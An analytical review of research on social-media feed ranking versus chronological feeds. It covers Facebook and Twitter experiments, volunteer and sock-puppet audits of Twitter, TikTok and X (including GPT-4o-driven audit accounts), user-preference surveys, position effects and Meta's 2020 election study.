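By 2020, the oldest accounts in Twitter's holdout group had kept a chronological feed for four years, and newer accounts had never had any other kind. Two Facebook tests, which news outlets reported in 2021 from internal documents, instead recorded what people did when they lost a ranked feed they were used to.

The first dates from 2014. According to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), which summarizes a Washington Post report, people without the algorithm spent less time in their News Feeds, posted and interacted less, and logged in less often. ETCentric says in one place that Facebook turned the ranking off, and in another that Facebook let users turn it off. If users chose for themselves, the comparison is much weaker.

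Kantrowitz (2021) reported the second test in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, published in his newsletter Big Technology, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes his findings at length. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off almost all ranking for 0.05 percent of users. Engagement dropped and people hid 50 percent more posts, but they spent more time scrolling and saw more advertisements, so Facebook made more money. Users saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook normally held such posts back because users complained about them, so some of the annoyance may have come from losing that filter rather than from the order of the posts.

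The researcher guessed that frustrated people were scrolling further to find something interesting. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, who published the internal document in 2022, mention in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that duller posts may also give people fewer reasons to leave the feed for a profile or page, so some of the extra scrolling may have replaced time elsewhere in the app.

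People's early and later reactions to losing ranking may differ. They might scroll more at first, looking for the posts they are used to getting, and visit less once they stop finding them. That would explain why people scrolled more in the 2018 test but logged in less in the 2014 test. Techdirt also suggests that annoyed users might eventually leave, and Facebook would then lose the extra revenue. But the tests took place four years apart on different versions of the feed, and neither Techdirt nor ETCentric gives their length. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by the same three reporters, describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee reported that usage and engagement dropped "immediately" wherever Facebook disabled ranking, which complicates this explanation. Weekly figures for the same users would show whether their reactions changed over time.

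An amplification ratio would also depend on when it was measured. In the first weeks, extra scrolling by chronological users would raise the reach of every author in their feeds and make ranking look weaker. Months later, fewer log-ins by those users would lower that reach and make ranking look stronger, even if the model had not changed.

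## Measuring exposure from outside the platform

Few researchers have access to a platform's own logs. Some platforms offer an API, which lets programs request data, but Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that an API provides posts without any information about how the algorithm chooses among them. Outside researchers therefore record volunteers' feeds, run their own accounts, or estimate exposure from users' public activity, such as retweets.

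### Feeds donated by volunteers

A browser extension can copy the posts that appear on a volunteer's screen. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, used one to study 463 French Twitter users in March and early April 2023. The volunteers had heard about the project from newspapers, radio or advertisements on Twitter. In return they got a report on the political diversity of their feeds.

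The extension recorded what the ranking had picked. To find out what it had picked from, the researchers used Twitter's API to count the tweets that participants' followed accounts had published. They skipped accounts that only one participant followed, which cut the number from 182,000 to 42,000. The remaining accounts still supplied 90 percent of the tweets from followed accounts that appeared on participants' screens. Amplification is then

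amplification = (fraction of the group's tweets that appeared ÷ fraction of all followed accounts' tweets that appeared − 1) × 100%

Suppose the accounts a participant follows published 2,000 tweets in two weeks, and 200 of them, or 10 percent, appeared on the participant's screen. If left-wing accounts published 400 of those tweets and 50 appeared, their rate is 12.5 percent. That is 25 percent above the participant's average, so their amplification is 25 percent. The other accounts' amplification is about −6 percent. Because the formula compares each group with the participant's own average, one group's amplification can be positive only if another's is negative. In Twitter's holdout study, every party had positive amplification, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

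Bouchaud and colleagues split the results by the politics of the participants and of the accounts they followed.

| Participants | Followed accounts | Amplification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left (51 people) | Far left | +21.8% | 5.0 to 42.6 |
| Far left | Right | −11.2% | −32.8 to 12.4 |
| Left and center-left (92) | Similar views | +21.1% | 10.6 to 32.6 |
| Left and center-left | Further left | −10.2% | −27.7 to 7.4 |
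| Left and center-left | Right | −31.4% | −45.7 to −19.9 |
| Center-right (33) | Similar views | −23.8% | −43.9 to −2.6 |
| Center-right | Far left | +44.1% | −28.1 to 145.6 |
| Center-right | Further right | +88.0% | 31.3 to 168.0 |

The ranking favored like-minded accounts for people on the left and did the opposite for people on the center-right. But the intervals are very wide. Three of the eight include zero, and the true figure for accounts to the right of the center-right participants could plausibly be 31 percent or 168 percent. Too few far-right users volunteered to make an estimate for them possible.

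The formula also leaves out tweets from accounts that participants did not follow, which made up about 37 percent of their feeds, because nobody can list all the tweets the ranking might have chosen from. For both groups on the left, far-right tweets were about four times as common among these tweets as among those from followed accounts. For the center-right, they were about twice as common. The table therefore omits what may be the ranking's largest political effect.

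Other results have tighter intervals. Toxic tweets (insults, threats and obscenities) were 49 percent more common in the feeds than in the pool of published tweets, with an interval of 38 to 61 percent. They made up about 2.2 percent of the pool, so the increase adds roughly one toxic tweet in every hundred. These figures come from January and early February 2023, and the researchers measured a 32 percent increase for the month before.

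The pool of published tweets resembles a chronological feed averaged over every possible login time. But three-quarters of the tweets on participants' screens were less than 12 hours old, and a chronological feed would also have favored recent tweets. Bouchaud and colleagues found that tweets from a participant's own small community appeared about twice as often as expected from their share of the pool. Some of that excess may arise only because people in the same community are online at the same hours.

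Researchers can remove this ambiguity by rebuilding the chronological feed at the moment of each visit. The American audit of February 2023, which also asked users what they wanted, did this. Researchers also recorded feeds during the 2023 experiment on X. But a desktop extension misses whatever people read on their phones, and volunteers are rarely typical. In the American audit, 76.7 percent of participants leaned left. Efstratiou and colleagues corrected for this by pairing each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a left-leaning one of similar age, education, income and other traits, which excluded more than half of the sample.

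Their reanalysis also shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a difference between feeds. The ranked feed's rightward tilt disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Elon Musk, the most visible account in both feeds. The ranking may have promoted agitating posts and accounts close to Musk, regardless of party. But if Musk replied to accounts because of their politics, controlling for his replies removes part of a political effect. Efstratiou and colleagues describe their work as an account of what users experienced, not a strict test of cause.

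### Accounts that researchers control

A researcher who uses sock-puppet accounts decides what the platform learns about each user. They create several accounts, give each a history, let them browse, and compare the feeds of accounts that differ in one respect. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes a tool called SOAP that stores everything a platform sends to such an account's browser, in the original order. SOAP involves no real person's data and saves each post when the platform recommends it, whereas people who collect donated data later may find that some posts are no longer available.

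An early example shows why capturing the feed itself matters. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) released 15 "drifter" bots on Twitter from July to December 2019. The bots all chose their actions at random according to the same rules and differed only in the first account they followed, which ranged from *The Nation* on the left to *Breitbart News* on the right. Bots that started on the left drifted toward the center, while those that started on the right stayed on the right.

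Chen and colleagues compared the politics of tweets in the bots' timelines with those of tweets by the accounts the bots followed, and found no strong or consistent bias. But they fetched the timelines through Twitter's API, which did not supply the ranked feed that people saw in the app. Their study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how early follows shape a user's surroundings, but very little about ranking.

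### The TikTok audit of 2024

TikTok opens on its For You feed, where an algorithm chooses almost all of the short videos. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited this feed for 27 weeks, from 30 April to 11 November 2024.

Each week the researchers created 21 accounts for imaginary people aged 22 to 24 and ran each on its own phone, with a false GPS position and an internet connection that placed it in New York, Texas or Georgia. In each state, three accounts first watched Democratic videos and three watched Republican ones. Three more accounts in Georgia skipped this stage and served as neutral users.

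The partisan accounts each watched, for a minute apiece, up to 400 videos from channels that the researchers had matched across parties by followers and likes. After a one-day pause, each account spent six days on the For You feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. The researchers reset the phones to factory settings before the next week's round.

They attempted 567 runs and kept 323. They kept a run only if at least 150 videos were watched both in that run and in its paired run from the other party, though their preregistered minimum was 500. Many runs failed because of lost internet connections or suspended accounts. The successful runs produced 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos.

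Only 22.8 percent of those videos had an English transcript. Three language models used the transcripts to classify, by majority vote, whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked. To check whether the missing transcripts mattered, three political science students watched samples of the videos without transcripts. Fewer of these were political, but those that were had a similar party mix.

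Republican accounts got about 11.5 percent more videos favorable to their own side than Democratic accounts, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more videos favorable to the other side. These figures appear to be percentage points, because their sum roughly matches the overall Republican skew of 0.2 that the researchers report. A skew of 0 would mean the two parties' accounts had mirror-image feeds. Attacks made up most of the second gap. Democratic accounts got videos attacking Democrats at a rate of 14.2 percent, while Republican accounts got videos attacking Republicans at a rate of 5.8 percent. Praise for the other party was about equally rare for both, at 2.9 and 2.3 percent.

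Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. They simulated feeds that picked videos in proportion to likes, plays, followers or other public measures. None produced a skew near 0.2, and many leaned Democratic. They also checked whether Democrats comment more on Republican videos than Republicans do on Democratic ones, which might lead the system to send Republican videos to Democrats. In their sample, Republicans commented more on the other party's videos, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

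TikTok also uses signals that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch. The researchers calculated that, to explain the result, a hidden difference in engagement would have to be 9.4 times as large as the biggest Republican advantage in the public measures. That makes popularity an unlikely explanation, although viewing time could matter far more to the ranking than any public count.

These checks cannot rule out a difference in supply. The simulated feeds drew on videos that TikTok had already recommended to the accounts, so they don't show how many Republican and Democratic videos existed. The starting channels are also a weak point, because eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones belonged mostly to independent creators. The system may treat an account that has watched several hundred clips of members of Congress as interested in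 politics in general, and an account that has watched partisan influencers as interested in that kind of video. This could produce both gaps without any rule about parties.

TikTok suits the design because users have little control over the For You feed, so researchers can run an account without following anyone. On a network built around follows, they have to invent a follow list for each account, and any difference between two feeds partly reflects whom they chose. But the audit has no chronological baseline. It compares Republican accounts with Democratic ones, so it measures whether the system treats them symmetrically, not how much it amplifies either side. It also covers only each account's first week.

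### AI agents on X

X offers a chronological feed, which *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* used as a baseline in an audit with 1,120 accounts between 5 and 28 November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran each account according to a description of an imaginary American's age, home town, education and political type. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Each account had four sessions a day in the ranked feed and four in the chronological one.

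| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 9.1 to 19.8 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 15.8 to 31.9 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6 to 2.1 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 14.4 to 69.7 |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | 23.7 to 41.6 |

Right-leaning posts gained 22 percent for left-leaning accounts and 25 percent for right-leaning ones. Such similar gains are hard to explain as the system showing people what they agree with. Toxic posts gained 80 percent for left-leaning accounts but did not change significantly for right-leaning ones.

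Because the same instructions can run many accounts, the researchers could also change what X knew about a user without changing how the user behaved. They gave some copies of each imaginary person a different age, a name suggesting a different gender, or an internet address in another place. On average, these changes made almost no difference, but they sometimes did for particular imaginary people, in either direction. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance.

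A study of volunteers could not have done this, since nobody can change a volunteer's age and keep everything else the same. But the accounts were new, and GPT-4o may not act like a real conservative retiree. The instructions also pushed the agents to react to at least one post in five. And the agents chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so one of X's algorithms had already shaped the chronological baseline.

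### How sock-puppet audits fail

Platforms ban fake accounts, including those that researchers use for audits. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024, which ended the election audit before it could measure whether the skew continued after the vote. Mosnar and colleagues, who tried to repeat earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025, lost five accounts during the work and found another 15 banned afterwards. They had to drop Italy from the study because TikTok banned their accounts there so quickly.

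The repeat took about nine person-months of work over five months, partly because one earlier team's code was incomplete and another's had disappeared. Watching a video for longer had replaced following an account as the strongest signal. TikTok's recommendations may have changed, but Mosnar and colleagues found another possible reason when they requested the accounts' data under European privacy law. TikTok had recorded what the accounts watched but not most of their likes and follows. Ordinary accounts on TikTok's website had the same problem, while actions in the phone app registered normally. An auditor who doesn't check whether the platform received the follows could wrongly conclude that they don't affect recommendations.

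Chance also affects what an account sees. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts that behaved identically, the hashtags on their videos overlapped by only about 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in the earlier study. An auditor who compares one Republican account with one Democratic account could easily mistake this noise for a finding, so an audit needs pairs of identical accounts to measure the noise and many accounts to average it out.

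Using fake accounts also carries a legal risk. Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake because, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains, the platform or other users might otherwise treat them differently. Hiding this can conflict with anti-fraud laws and the platform's terms. The researchers who audited X worked with a law clinic and cite a 2018 American court decision in favor of researchers who break terms of service.

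### Working back from retweets

Sometimes all that survives is a record of who reacted to what. The share formula that Pisani and colleagues fitted to Italian retweets is one part of a larger model, which they published in October 2026. For each user and each politician or news outlet, the model calculates

expected retweets = posts seen × the account's share of them × chance of a retweet once seen

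The method estimates the number of posts a user saw as a fixed minimum plus a multiple of the user's retweet count for the previous month. The weight in the share formula depends on whether people with similar retweets favored the account. The chance of a retweet is the fraction of the account's posts that the user retweeted last month, raised to the power δ (delta). If a user retweeted 4 of an outlet's 100 posts, the chance is 4 percent when δ is 1 and 20 percent when δ is 0.5.

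A computer then searches for the settings that best reproduce each month's actual retweets. But retweet counts depend on both the number of views and the chance that each view leads to a retweet. Five retweets could come from 100 views with a 5 percent chance each, or from 50 views with a 10 percent chance. The model uses assumed formulas for both exposure and engagement to separate them.

In 54 of 55 months, the model reproduced users' retweets better than simply assuming that everyone would repeat their retweets from the previous month. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. This is good evidence that the model describes retweeting, but weaker evidence about exposure, because nobody compared the estimated views with what users actually saw. A few hundred donated feeds from the same months would have allowed that check.

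Pisani and colleagues simulated a chronological feed by showing each user only posts from accounts the user had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how much those accounts posted. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, but rose in about a third of the simulations. Audiences overlapped more in every simulation when all users switched to the chronological feed, and in 86 percent of simulations when only a tenth switched.

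Several assumptions limit these results. The simulation treats a retweet in the previous month as a follow, so it omits accounts that people follow and read but did not retweet that month. It also assumes that users see as many posts as before, although people in Facebook's 2018 test scrolled further without ranking. The data cover only people who retweeted at least one of these accounts in every month of a calendar year, which left between 7,400 and 9,400 users a month out of at least 60,000.

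### Comparing the methods

| Method | Real users? | Phone use | Main sample bias | Cause or description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated feeds | Yes | Desktop extensions miss it | Volunteers differ from other users, and both Twitter samples had few people on the right | Describes how a ranked feed differs from the posts of followed accounts; with both feeds from the same moment, shows what switching does to that user's exposure |
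| Scripted accounts | No | Possible, with a phone for each account | Researchers choose the starting channels or follows, and accounts are new | Shows the effect of the one thing that differs between accounts, but not why the system reacts to it |
| AI-agent accounts | No | The X audit used a web browser | The language model's idea of each kind of person, and accounts are new | Shows the effect of switching feeds or changing a profile, for users who behave like the agents |
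| Models of retweets | Yes, but their exposure is an estimate | Includes retweets from any device | Only people who react often and in public | Describes past engagement; its predictions about another feed depend on the model's assumptions |

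## Telling the ranking's effect from what users want

Suppose a ranked feed shows a user three times as many posts by an activist as a chronological feed would. The ranking may be promoting the activist to a user who doesn't much care, or the model may have correctly predicted that this user likes the activist best. The amplification ratio is 3 in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need evidence of what the user wants that doesn't come from the ranking itself.

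### The platforms' case

Platforms answer that people have already shown what they want by using ranked feeds more. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made this case to reporters in Australia on 10 September 2026, shortly after the government there proposed that platforms offer everyone a feed of only the accounts they follow. Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes him as saying "the average user experience gets much worse" without ranking. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports that he said engagement falls by up to 50 percent and satisfaction scores also drop steeply.

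Instagram's chief argues that brands and publishers post more than friends do, so a newest-first feed buries friends' posts. He says people then lose interest and visit less, so everyone who posts reaches fewer people. *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he expected this to hurt creators who rely on the app for an audience. *Instagram Exec Thinks People Don't Actually Want A Chronological Feed* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him calling the people who ask for chronological feeds a "very vocal minority".

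The claim about usage is well founded. Twitter's internal experiments found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, and people whose ranking was switched off in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram spent much less time there. But companies train these models to raise engagement, so a drop in engagement without ranking shows that the training worked, which few people doubted. Constantin notes that supporters of the Australian plan regard time on the platform as part of the harm, so they are hoping for the result Mosseri warns about.

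Constantin also argues that Instagram created the crowding by rewarding professional accounts for posting a lot. That is less convincing, because a chronological feed rewards frequent posting even more. A better reply is that people chose whom to follow while the ranking was filtering their feeds. Someone who followed 200 brands while the ranking hid most of their posts starts seeing all their posts after switching to a chronological feed, and would probably unfollow many of the brands within a few weeks.

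Satisfaction scores may be better evidence of what users want than engagement is, because they come from asking people. The strength of that evidence depends on what Instagram asked, and on whether respondents had just lost their ranked feed or had used a chronological one long enough to adjust which accounts they followed.

### Asking users about every post

Economists call preferences inferred from behavior revealed preferences. They usually trust these more than stated preferences, because people may not do what they say, or may give the answers they think researchers want. Some psychologists reply that much clicking is automatic. Posts that express anger or attack the reader's own group draw attention before the reader has decided whether they are worth reading, so a model trained on clicks would show more of them than the reader would choose on reflection.

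If clicks reflect considered wishes, people should say they want the posts in their ranked feed more than the newest posts from the accounts they follow. Milli and colleagues tested this on their 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, using the top ten tweets, excluding advertisements, from each person's ranked and chronological feeds. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The browser extension covered the page while it copied the ranked tweets so participants couldn't read them yet.

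Participants then saw all of the roughly 20 tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the tweet's author was expressing, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Because tweets from the two feeds were mixed together, participants' opinions of algorithms in general could hardly have affected the comparison.

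The table gives the differences between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers for the chronological timeline varied. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
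| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side (out-group animosity) | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling toward their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feeling toward the other side | −0.17 |
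| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Readers felt happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This contradicted a hypothesis that Milli and colleagues had registered in advance, that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They expected this because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back, and people presumably come back to what makes them feel good.

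The last two rows matter most here. Participants wanted the ranked tweets only a little more than the newest ones, a weak result for a system with a detailed record of what each of them had liked and clicked. They wanted the ranked political tweets less. Since the overall figure is slightly positive, the ranking probably did better with tweets on other subjects. So ranking could improve the average user's feed, as Mosseri says, and still serve people badly on politics, as critics say.

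The follow list can't explain why the ranked feed's tweets were angrier, because both feeds depend on it. A taste for the angrier posts from those accounts can't explain it either, unless participants concealed that taste. They may have, since it is mildly embarrassing to admit to enjoying political fights. But concealment could explain away the −0.18 only if it was more common for the ranked feed's political tweets than for the chronological feed's. It might have been, given how much angrier the ranked feed's political tweets were.

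The set-up also differed from ordinary reading because participants had to consider every tweet, whereas a user can scroll past one in half a second. A few striking tweets may also affect people more than an average over ten tweets would indicate. The results held when the researchers used only the first five tweets from each feed, and GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' emotions and politics pointed the same way as the participants' ratings. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally. Of the participants, 53 percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The effects on feelings about the two parties were immediate reactions to single tweets, so they don't show that anyone's opinion of the other party was lower a week later.

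### A feed built from stated preferences

If clicks are a poor guide to what people want, a feed can instead rank posts by what people say they want, as Milli and colleagues did in their third timeline. A tweet scored 1 if the participant said they wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they did not want to see them. The timeline showed the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

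The third timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of this political improvement came from showing participants fewer tweets from their political opponents. They saw fewer attacks on their own party, while attacks on the opposing party stayed about as common. The third timeline did not differ significantly from the ranked feed in how it made readers feel about either party.

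So a feed can give people more of what they say they want and still show them mostly posts from their own political side. This is discouraging for legislators who hope user control will reduce polarization, although polite tweets by political opponents may have been too rare among the 20 for anyone to ask for them.

With only three possible scores, ties are common. If a participant wanted 7 of the 20 tweets and was indifferent to 8, the tie-break fills three of the ten places. Milli and colleagues changed the rule to break ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side. The resulting timeline did not raise people's exposure to their own side, and it had much less hostility than either existing feed, which means a good deal of the hostility was in tweets that people didn't mind losing.

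Earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, suggests the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. This may be because people favor their own race or religion partly by reflex and would rather not, but favor their own party deliberately. If so, whether ranking by stated preference broadens a feed depends on whether the division is racial, religious or political.

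Some evidence from companies also suggests that surveys measure something clicks miss. At a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms, participants agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in a ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. Revealed preferences can therefore conflict, since the posts that get the most clicks today may not be the ones that keep people on the platform next year.

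### How position affects clicks

Clicks are also a flawed measure of what users want because people click more on the posts a ranking puts first. This problem would remain even if people clicked only on what they truly wanted.

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured the ranking's effect by showing the same posts in different positions. In August 2025, 585 American Reddit users each looked at three screenshots of r/popular, the site's feed of trending posts. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and participants had two minutes to pick one to three they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts, so a post in first place for one participant might be seventh for another but kept nearly the same neighbors. Whether participants saw the numbers of comments and upvotes made no detectable difference.

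Participants picked the top post in about 36 percent of the feeds and a post in the lower half in about 23 percent, a drop of roughly a third. The odds of engagement, meaning the chance that someone picks a post divided by the chance that they don't, were about 40 percent lower for posts in the lower half than for the same posts at the top.

Moving a post from the lower half to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.7. A participant's interest in the post's topic multiplied them by 1.4, and coming from a community the participant visited often multiplied them by 2.1. Position mattered about as much as participants' tastes, yet only 27 of the 585 participants (4.6 percent) named position as a reason for their choices, while nearly all named the content.

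Participants picked lower posts less often, but position had no significant effect on how they rated posts for relevance, quality or whether they seemed misleading. Someone who had only the click data would conclude that readers preferred the top post.

A screenshot of ten posts is a mild test of position, because people can see all ten, whereas on a live feed they may stop scrolling before they reach the lower posts. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, describe a feed they run on Bluesky that shows posts about research papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. In data up to September 2025, users were four times as likely to like a post that had appeared first in their feed as one that had never been higher than fifth. No model chose the order, so the feed wasn't placing the most appealing posts on top. But Greenwood and Garg point out that the order wasn't randomized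 either, and that some people may open the feed just after a friend posts in order to like that post. The fourfold gap probably includes some of those likes, so Chan and colleagues' smaller figure is the safer estimate of the effect of position alone.

A ranking model can reinforce its own earlier rankings. Suppose two posts would appeal equally to readers, but one is at the top and the other is in the lower half. If they perform as the Reddit posts did, the first gets 36 clicks from every 100 people and the second gets 23. A model that learns from these counts without correcting for position will predict that the first post is more than one and a half times as likely to get a click, and will keep it at the top. Engineers can reduce this error by shuffling some posts at random and measuring how many clicks a higher position adds. Chan and colleagues suggest such shuffling to get reactions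 that depend less on rank.

A post gets more clicks when it appears first, so a click doesn't prove that the user wanted that particular post. But a chronological feed also has a first post, so this advantage can't explain a 50 percent fall in total engagement when a platform removes ranking.

### Political news on Facebook, from available to clicked

Another way to separate ranking from choice is to follow posts through the system and see where the audiences of the left and right diverge. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, a 2023 study by Meta staff and outside academics, did this for 208 million American adults from September 2020 to January 2021. Iyer (2023) summarizes the study in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. For each of about 640,000 links to political news, the researchers counted three audiences: everyone who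 could have seen the link (the potential audience), everyone who saw it in their feed (the exposed audience), and everyone who clicked, reacted, commented or reshared (the engaged audience).

Here is how that might look for one link, with invented numbers.

| Audience | Liberals | Conservatives | Conservative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have seen the link | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Saw it | 200 | 300 | 60% |
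| Engaged with it | 5 | 20 | 80% |

The first row depends on people's friends and the Pages and Groups they have joined. The ranking acts between the first and second rows, and people decide what to react to between the second and third.

The study found this pattern across Facebook, with liberal and conservative audiences further apart at each stage. The researchers measured how conservative the audience was for the news each group got, then compared the two groups. For news sites that people saw, the gap was about 35 percentage points, as it would be if the typical site in a conservative's feed had a 70 percent conservative audience and the typical site in a liberal's feed had a 35 percent one.

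Much of the separation existed before any ranking. News from Pages and Groups had far more segregated audiences than news from friends. The researchers attribute this to choice, because people pick Pages and Groups for their politics much more than they pick friends for theirs. Misinformation had mostly conservative audiences, and ranking and sharing did not make those audiences more segregated.

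This is good evidence that users' choices account for a large part of the divide, but it doesn't measure the ranking's part. Whether a person sees an available post also depends on how often they log in and how far they scroll. The ranking relies on past clicks, so the second row partly reflects earlier choices, and those clicks depended in part on where earlier rankings had placed the posts. Facebook also recommends Pages and Groups, so some of what the study counts as choice began as another algorithm's suggestion. A chronological feed for the same users would have shown how far apart the audiences are without ranking, but none of the three audiences comes from one. The results also cover only links to political news, which made up just 3.9 percent of what American adults saw on Facebook in those months.

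### Why polls and usage disagree

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 percent of Americans say they prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent say they prefer algorithmic ones, which makes Mosseri's minority the largest group. Among the heaviest social media users, more prefer algorithmic feeds (44 percent) than chronological ones (38 percent). The poll dates from the summer of 2026 or shortly before, since Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) described it as recent on 30 August.

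Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. A poll counts each person once, while a platform's usage figures count each hour. Suppose a fifth of users are heavy users who spend three hours a day on social media, and the rest spend 20 minutes (both figures are invented). For YouGov's totals to come out right, the light users must prefer chronological feeds by 48 percent to about 22. If every answer counted in proportion to the person's hours, the chronological lead would shrink from 20 points to 4. So a company that judges by time spent hears mostly from the people who like its ranking best. (People who quit because they couldn't stand the ranked feed appear in the poll, but not in the company's figures at all.)

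Defaults account for some of the rest, because most people use whatever feed the app opens on. Instagram's chronological option isn't easy to find, so low use of it is weak evidence that people don't want it. Yildirim reports that Mosseri told the Australian press there was "definitely room to improve" how easily people discover the option.

The poll also has weaknesses. People who prefer a chronological feed in the abstract may be picturing the updates from friends that Facebook showed years ago, but today they would get the feed Mosseri describes, full of brands. Others may be expressing distrust of the companies or a wish to spend less time on their phones. They could sincerely want that and still fail to do it every evening.

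The split between heavy and light users could have several causes. People who enjoy ranked feeds may use them more. Heavy users also give the model more to learn from, so they may get better feeds. Sky TG24 suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and come to appreciate it, and adds that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. If young people both use social media more and mind ranking less, heavy use itself may have little effect on preference. A poll taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

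A platform could test which feed users prefer by giving randomly chosen users a month of each, in random order, after helping them prune their follow lists. It would then ask each person to choose one to keep, with neither option preselected. Their answers would be stated preferences based on recent experience, and the platform could check them against which feed each person went on to use.

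## The Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020

A platform can also test whether a feed changes people's politics by assigning feeds at random and surveying users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried this with a team of outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, describes the experiment, which gave some users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left others with the ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

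The chronological feed changed what people saw and how long they stayed, but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. Some headline writers concluded that Facebook had not ruined politics, which is a broader claim than the experiment could support.

### Recruiting and assigning users

Meta put survey invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. Iyer reports that the Facebook invitation went to 14.6 million people, of whom about 194,000, or 1.3 percent, agreed to take part. The researchers drew the samples for several experiments from these volunteers. Participants agreed to answer five surveys and share records of their activity on the platform. The researchers also invited them to let software track their internet use elsewhere.

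Two of the surveys came before the feeds changed, one came in October, one just after the election on 3 November, and one in December. This timetable comes from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which describes a sister experiment.

Guess and colleagues predicted that the chronological feed would reduce disagreement over issues and affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. But they also predicted that people would know less about the campaign and participate less in politics.

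The volunteers were not typical users. In Nyhan and colleagues' sample, 51 percent had a college degree, 54 percent were Democrats or leaned that way, and participants used Facebook more often than other users. To estimate effects on attitudes, both teams gave extra weight to people who were underrepresented in their samples, using traits such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active. Weighting corrects only for measured traits, and people who accept an invitation that nearly everyone ignores may be unusual in other ways. Such differences don't bias the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups, but they do limit which users the result describes.

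### Less time and a different mix of posts

The clearest effect of the chronological feed was that people spent less time on the platform. The project's own summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), compares each group with the average American who used the platform at least once a month. People with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time per day than that average user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The chronological feed therefore cut time by about 21 percent (from 173 to 137, if the average user is 100).

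Iyer's primer gives a much larger effect, stating that the chronological group spent 73 percent less time than the control group. This looks like a misreading, because 73 percent is how much more time the control group spent than ordinary users. The primer uses the figure correctly a few paragraphs later, when it describes an experiment on reshared posts.

People in the chronological group moved some of their time to other apps. Over the whole study, they spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok (up 36 percent, or about a minute and a half a day) and 5.63 more hours on YouTube (up 20 percent, or just under four minutes a day). Both apps rank what they show, so one effect of the experiment was to move people from one ranked feed to others.

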